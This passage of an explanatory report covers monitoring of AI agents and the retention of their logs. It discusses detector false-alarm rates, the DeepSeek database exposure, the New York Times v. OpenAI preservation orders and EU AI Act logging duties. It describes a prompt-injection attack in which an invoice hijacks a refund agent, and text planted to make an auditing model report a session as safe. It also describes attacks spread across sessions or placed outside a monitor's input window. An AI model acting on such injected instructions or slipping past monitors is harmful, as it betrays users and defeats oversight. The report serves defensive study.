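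The experiment then replaced the malicious instructions with legitimate notices. False alarms rose from 1.1 per cent before the retraining to 38.9 per cent for one agent and 76.7 per cent for the other. The detector had apparently learned to recognise pop-ups rather than malicious instructions. An operator that looked only at successful attacks would have called the retraining a complete success, while its users would have had to dismiss alarms on a large share of harmless pop-ups. Attackers could also adapt again, since the zeros apply only to the attacks the detector had been retrained to catch.

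### When attacks are rare

In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples. Real attacks are probably much rarer. Suppose a service handles one million sessions a day and ten of them are attacks. Its detector finds 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless sessions:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
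- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / 10,009.5, or about one in 1,050

If staff spent five minutes on each alert, they would need more than 830 hours a day, a full day's work for about 104 people. They would also see over a thousand false alarms for every real one, so they would probably dismiss the real one too.

The same detector looks very different in a test with more attacks:

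| Share of sessions that are attacks | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 44%, as in AgentDrift | 99% |
| 2% | 66% |
| 0.001%, as in the example | 0.1% |

In the example, at least half the alerts would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless session in 105,000. None of these experiments used enough harmless traces to establish a rate that low. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, a word-based classifier raised no false alarms on 825 harmless traces, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.4 per cent. At a million sessions a day, that would mean up to 4,000 false alerts daily.

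*PVDetector* (2026) sets its detectors' thresholds so that they flag at most one of 100 harmless queries. This makes the detectors roughly comparable, but a sample of 100 is too small to guarantee a false-positive rate of 1 per cent in use. A detector that flags 3 per cent of harmless queries would still meet the limit about one time in five.

The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. The statistical model in the table flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary harmless traces and 38.7 per cent of hard negatives, which are harmless traces that resemble attacks. If the shop's employees often email customer lists to a delivery company, many of its harmless sessions will resemble theft, and a false alarm rate measured on ordinary office work will be too low for the shop.

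#### A second check

The usual remedy is to check flagged sessions again with a different detector. If that detector confirms 90 per cent of the real attacks and 1 per cent of the false alarms, about 8.6 true alerts and 100 false ones remain each day. A small team could handle that number, and about one alert in 13 would be real. The second check would also miss roughly one attack a day that the first had caught.

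This calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. But the 10,000 harmless sessions that reach the second check are the ones that most resembled attacks by the first check's criteria. An accountant who has the agent send 400 customer records to an auditor could easily set off both checks. If the second check confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 1 per cent, 5,000 would remain, and only about one alert in 590 would be real.

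Abbasi and colleagues measured agreement between AlignmentCheck's two models on which traces to flag. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found a score of 0.69. Two monitors with the rates in the table would have scored below 0.5 on either data set if their mistakes were independent, so these two evidently shared many mistakes. That isn't surprising, because they had the same prompt and read the same records.

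A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence from the first. For the invoice attack, the shop could look up whether anyone at the company had written to the recipient before, or ask the employee whether she had wanted an email sent.

### Other limits of automated monitoring

#### Slow attacks

AgentDrift's traces have 3 to 11 steps. Real sessions can be far longer, as with the OpenAI agents whose transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The neural network tested by Abbasi and colleagues takes only the last 16 tool calls as input, so an attack near the start of a long session could fall outside that window.

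An attacker can also spread an attack across several sessions, as in OWASP's healthcare example. If the attacker had used 40 invoices to request one customer's details at a time, no single session would have contained a bulk search. To detect this, the shop would have to add up what its agent sends to each outside address over several weeks, and a patient attacker could make this harder by using several addresses.

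#### Changes in normal behaviour

A baseline goes out of date when the business changes. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of familiar tools from the detectors, as if the company had replaced its tools. With every name hidden, false alarms rose from 19.2 to 65.7 per cent for the statistical model and from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent for the neural network. When about half the calls used unfamiliar tools, the statistical model no longer did better than a version that ignored tool names.

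Hiding some of the tool names during training partly solved the problem, because the neural network learned to work without them. Its false alarm rate then stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Operators still need to recheck alert thresholds on their own traffic after adding tools, because thresholds also failed for the reconstruction of DriftNet, even though it can process the name of a tool it has never seen. Updating the baseline automatically could hide a slow attack, just as it could hide the compliance bot's drift.

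#### Detection after the harm

DriftNet reads recorded steps and can't block an action. In the invoice case, the email went out 37 seconds after the employee clicked the button, so a detector that waited for the session to end would have reported the theft only after it happened. Even a late report would have been much better than finding out two weeks later, because the shop could have warned the 40 customers the same day.

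To prevent the theft, the monitor would have to act on an unfinished trace. The agent searched for the customers 33 seconds before it sent the email, which is enough time for a quick check. The shop could hold outgoing emails and refunds until that check finishes and let harmless steps continue. But false alarms would then delay real customers' refunds as well as waste an analyst's time, so the shop could tolerate fewer of them.

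#### The cost of reading everything

The invoice session had reached about 9,000 tokens by its last model call. Reading one million such sessions a day, once each, would take 9 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is $9,000 a day, or about $3.3 million a year. AlignmentCheck would cost more because it rereads the earlier actions at every new step.

A small detector can reduce costs by screening every session first and passing only the flagged ones to a language model. The part of DriftNet that its developers trained has fewer than two million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a typical language model used for this work. If the small detector flagged 1 per cent of sessions, the language model would process only about 10,000 a day, for about $90. The drawback is that attacks the small detector misses never reach the language model.

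#### Instructions hidden in the records

A language model that reads a trace also reads whatever the attacker put in it. The invoice could have contained a second instruction telling any auditing model to report the session as safe. AlignmentCheck avoids most of this risk because it is given the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tools' outputs, so the text of the invoice would never reach it.

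Some risk remains because the hijacked agent writes the parameters of its own tool calls. The attacker could tell it to put a message to the monitoring model in the body of an email. An operator can limit the damage by giving the monitoring model no tools and accepting only a fixed set of answers from it. The attacker could then cause a wrong verdict at worst, and couldn't use the model to close alerts or delete logs.

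The operator also has to decide what happens when the monitor gives no usable answer. AlignmentCheck flags the step by default, which is safer but adds false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to answer 174 times on the AgentDojo traces, and leaving out those refusals lowers its false alarm rate there from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent.

### What official bodies recommend

Governments now expect operators to monitor agents closely. In May, CISA and its partners released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). According to TechInformed, it tells operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its memory use, internal reasoning and decisions, as well as its inputs and outputs. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring, alerts for anomalous behaviour and a way to halt agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor*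 requires Australian government agencies to monitor each agent continuously, and suggests checking for "goal drift", in which an agent moves away from its given objectives.

In the United States, NIST (2026) is preparing a cybersecurity profile for AI that will cover agent monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), its most detailed publication on the subject so far, mainly lists unsolved problems collected from three workshops and 87 papers. It concludes that best practices and validated methods are still "nascent". The obstacles include drift, cost, logs scattered across many systems, and models that may behave differently when monitored. Nobody has settled how to divide the work between automated checks and people. One workshop participant said it was unclear what to do after monitoring found an anomaly, a difficulty OpenAI also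 had in June.

The most basic obstacle on the list is a lack of ground truth, meaning reliable labels for what happened. Staff at the shop can investigate an alert and find that it was false, but they have no list of the attacks that caused no alert. They can therefore estimate how many alerts are real, but not how many attacks they miss.

The shop could partly measure how well its monitoring works by attacking itself. If it sent its agent 100 invoices a month with harmless hidden instructions and 80 of them set off an alert, it would know that its monitoring finds about 80 per cent of attacks like those. It should vary the wording and timing, and keep the test invoices out of the detector's training data. The shop would still learn little about how well its monitoring finds attacks it hasn't thought of.

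## What keeping logs costs and what the law requires

More detailed logs make monitoring more effective, but they are also worth stealing. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations in plain text.

The researchers had started by listing DeepSeek's roughly 30 public web addresses. Most looked harmless, but two unusual open ports (numbered channels for different kinds of traffic) led them within minutes to a ClickHouse database, a type that companies often use to store logs. It had no password. On a page for entering commands, they listed the database's tables and saw one named `log_stream`.

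The entries went back to 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz published its findings. Besides chats, they contained API keys, directory structures and details of internal services. Anyone who found the database had full control of it, so they could presumably have altered or deleted the logs as well as read them. Depending on the configuration, an intruder might also have been able to read other files on the server, including passwords, though Wiz didn't test this.

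Fortune (2025) reports that Wiz alerted DeepSeek and that, according to Wiz, DeepSeek promptly closed off access. Wiz doesn't say how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it first. To find out, DeepSeek would have needed a record of connections to the database, stored where an intruder who controlled the database couldn't reach it.

Encrypting the message text with a key stored elsewhere would have protected the chats. Encrypting the disk would not, because anyone with access to the database would have received the data already decrypted. Deleting entries after seven days would have reduced the exposure by about two thirds, assuming they arrived at a steady rate.

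### What makes AI logs sensitive

A stolen log of conversations would expose far more than the web server's log in the invoice example, which lists accounts, pages and times. The Decoder reports OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT logs often run to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) also lists files, login credentials and payment information among the things people entrust to ChatGPT.

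OWASP's web list already covers secrets in logs, but secrets are harder to keep out of a chat log. A developer can exclude a login form's password field from the log, but chat users type everything into one field. Someone who wants help with a program that won't connect to its database may paste in the whole settings file, including the password.

Agents add data to logs that no user typed, like the 40 customers' details in the invoice example. If an agent opens the payroll to calculate an average salary for a manager, a full log of the session contains every salary. If only five people can open the payroll but thirty developers can read the log, developers without payroll access can see everyone's salary.

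### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

An operator can limit these risks by deleting text quickly, unless a court forbids it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission, and other publishers joined the litigation. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, the publishers wanted ChatGPT's output so experts could analyze how it used news content and how often it attributed false statements to the publishers.

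OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. A judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York summarised the publishers' complaint that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its consumer logs since the day of the lawsuit (*In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025).

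OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out which customers the order affected:

| Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| The API, OpenAI's service for other companies' software | The API with zero data retention |

If the online shop's refund agent had used the ordinary API, OpenAI would have kept messages from the shop's customers beyond the usual 30 days, even though the shop and its customers had no part in the lawsuit. A privacy notice that promised deletion within 30 days would have become false even if the shop had changed nothing. With zero data retention, OpenAI would have had nothing to preserve, but the shop would have had to keep its own copy of anything it might need for an investigation.

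OpenAI formally objected on 3 June, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified such a broad order. Wang had already tried to reassure users by saying at a hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data wouldn't become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

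District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that it was a "permissible inference" that some people would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining chats would understate the amount of copying. The publishers also couldn't show what chats had contained once OpenAI had deleted them.

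Stein's inference doesn't obviously require keeping every deleted chat. People also delete chats about their health or their marriage. A random 1% of the deleted chats would probably have been enough to check whether they differed from the ones users kept, and OpenAI could have deleted the other 99% on schedule.

The two sides agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 websites the publishers named, wherever the requests come from, which is a far more targeted duty than the original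 order imposed.

OpenAI says the data it still holds date from April to September 2025, and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access them. The order came in May, but chats that users deleted in April could still have been within their 30-day retention period.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read stored conversations. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion. By the time The Decoder reported on the dispute, they were asking for 120 million and OpenAI was offering 20 million. The sample consisted of consumer chats chosen at random from December 2022 to November 2024, so it included none from the months covered by the preservation order.

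OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and give the publishers only the chats relevant to their claims, such as those that might contain text from a Times article. The publishers wanted all 20 million chats, and Wang agreed with them.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that chats without any of the publishers' text could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission. Experts arguing over whether ChatGPT mostly serves purposes unrelated to news have to look at the unrelated chats. If OpenAI had searched for the relevant chats, the publishers would also have had to trust it to find them.

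Wang relied on three safeguards. The sample was small, at most 0.2 per cent of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held. OpenAI would remove identifying details before handing it over, and a protective order restricted its use. OpenAI said that only the publishers' outside lawyers and their hired consultants would have access. Stein affirmed the decision on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

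Both companies overstated their case in public. OpenAI wrote of giving the Times "your private ChatGPT conversations" and mentioned the masking and the court's restrictions only later. In Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, a Times spokesperson denied that any user's privacy was at risk. But if the masking software missed an identifying detail in one chat in 1,000, 20,000 chats in the sample would still contain identifying details.

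OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied with the order. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that in March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million anonymous conversations that had recently come to light.

On 9 July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, write that the motion relies on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which the publishers say contradicts the company's earlier claims. Crane-Newman gives more detail in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*, though she writes for the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. The publishers allege that OpenAI concealed for two years that it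 could search its logs for their articles, and that it deleted billions of ChatGPT responses in violation of the preservation order. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false". The public version of the motion omits the testimony, so outsiders can't judge it.

The publishers also claim that OpenAI made the conversations it handed over unusable for analysis. Whether or not that is true, masking can remove evidence in this case, just as it could remove the attacker's address in the invoice example. A tool that removes every personal name will also remove a reporter's byline, which may be needed to identify the article.

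OpenAI opposed the motion on 14 August, denying that it had violated the order or misrepresented what it could search. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that one possible sanction would bar OpenAI itself from relying on the 20 million chats. The motion still appears to be undecided. The main question, whether training is fair use, is also undecided. OpenAI asked for a ruling that it is on 4 September, and The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) lists that request as pending on 5 November. Boursorama's *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier déposé par le ministère*, a translated Reuters report on a congressional letter about the case, also treats the question as open.

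A protective order kept the copyright sample out of public view, but other courts may decide differently. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered most of one user's ChatGPT conversations put on the public record, over OpenAI's objections. The user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 for violent content without telling the police, and the plaintiffs are suing over that decision. The judge allowed only weapon-making instructions and one name to be removed. Few users should expect the same, because the public interest in those conversations is unusually strong, but a company that stores conversations can't promise that no outsider will ever read them.

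### The EU's duty to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires some companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, unlike the order in the New York case, which a judge imposed on OpenAI after a dispute had begun. The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work.

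| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system in use and report risks and serious incidents |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |
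| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days |

Article 12 mostly leaves the choice of fields to the provider. The logs must record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The Act specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

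An ordinary web log would probably not satisfy Article 12 for a hiring system. It lacks the model version and the score, so nobody could use it to find out that an update had made the system worse.

Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only the logs a company controls, and a deployer that rents the system as an online service may control few of them. The deployer still has its own duty to monitor the system, so its contract should give it the right to export the provider's logs. The provider's instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

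The six-month minimum is short for security purposes. Six months is 181 to 184 days, depending on the time of year, which is at least a week less than OWASP's 191-day average for identifying a breach. A deployer that relied on Microsoft's 180-day default for audit logs would delete them one to four days before the legal minimum. Both articles also require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which may be longer than six months.

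#### From a log to an incident report

The logs help the provider meet two later duties. Article 72 requires it to actively collect data on how its systems perform, partly from deployers. If the data reveal a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report it, generally within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. A serious incident can be a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

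The general deadline for reporting an incident starts when the provider becomes aware of it, so a provider that rarely examined its logs would have a later deadline. Article 72 requires active monitoring, which in principle removes this advantage, but an authority would have to show that the provider had monitored too little.

The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. A provider could break this rule by replacing the model and deleting the old version in response to a complaint, even if the replacement was safer.

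Providers and deployers that breach their duties under the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies, the higher of the two is the limit. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

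#### An unfinished standard

The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards that companies would use to meet them weren't ready. ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging, describes the events a system should be able to log and an information model for recording them. It is meant to be used with a risk management process. In 2025 it was a draft international standard, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote.

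A company can already use the draft to design its logs, but conforming to it doesn't establish compliance with Article 12. Under the Act, a standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, so publication by ISO would not be enough. A supplier that advertises a product as "24970 compliant" should be able to name the edition it used and the Official Journal reference.

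### Keeping less personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what these logs may contain. Personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires, and a company may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose lasts. Possible future usefulness is not a sufficient purpose. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

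The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act requires a record of relevant events, which for most systems needn't include the full text of every document. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation can be a reason to process personal data and a ground for refusing to erase them. If an applicant asks the online shop to delete everything about her, the log entry for her score could therefore still stay for six months. But the shop couldn't use the AI Act to justify keeping three more copies of her CV in its developers' error logs.

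If the shop replaces her name with a code, the record is also still personal data under the GDPR as long as the shop can connect the code to her. But a leak of the coded log alone would do her much less harm.

### A hiring system that meets both duties

Suppose the shop receives 5,000 applications a year for its European warehouses. A supplier's AI system scores each CV from 0 to 100 and writes a short assessment, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The supplier is the provider and the shop the deployer. The shop could divide its records like this:

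| Store | Contents | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Application number, time, versions of the model and the job profile, score, recruiter's code and decision | The staff who monitor the system | Two years |
| Content store | The CV and the written assessment, encrypted | Two compliance officers, who must enter a reason | Six months after the decision |
| Link table | The applicant's name and application number | The personnel department | Six months after the decision |

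The GDPR requires the shop to justify its retention periods. In Germany, a rejected applicant generally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination and another three to sue. Six months covers both deadlines, with a month to spare. The system scores an application before the recruiter decides on it, so each score also stays traceable to an applicant for at least the AI Act's minimum period.

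The event log needs a longer retention period because the shop wants to compare this year's hiring with last year's. Once the shop deletes the link table, most of the remaining entries no longer identify anyone. Exact times still could, because an applicant's confirmation email may show the same minute. The shop should therefore reduce the times to dates when it deletes the table. The log also contains information about the recruiters, and a manager could use it to see who works slowly. The shop should prohibit that use and restrict access to the log to prevent it.

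Suppose the supplier updates the model on 1 March. In May, a rejected applicant complains that the system lowered her score because she had spent two years caring for a child.

1. The monitoring staff compare scores before and after the update. The share of applicants who scored below 40 has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, though the job profile hasn't changed. They can establish this without opening a CV.
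2. The compliance officers read her CV and 100 others from the content store. Most of the CVs with unexpectedly low scores have a gap in employment. The store logs each time they open one.
3. The shop stops using the system and informs the supplier and the authority. The supplier has to assess whether this is a serious incident, because discrimination may breach laws that protect fundamental rights.
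4. The shop suspends deletion for every application that the new version scored. Other applications expire as usual.

With only the event log, the shop would have known that scores had fallen but not why, and with only the CVs, it might not have known which version of the model had rejected her. Because the log records the model version, the shop could suspend deletion of only about three months of applications, whereas OpenAI had to preserve everything.

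If she complained after ten months, the shop could still see the fall in scores, but it would have deleted the CVs that could explain it. The shop could reduce this risk by masking names, photos and contact details on a random 5 per cent of CVs and keeping those for two years, which would be about 500 at any time. A list of employers and dates can still identify a person, so these CVs would remain personal data, and the shop would need to show why a smaller sample, such as 50, wouldn't be enough.
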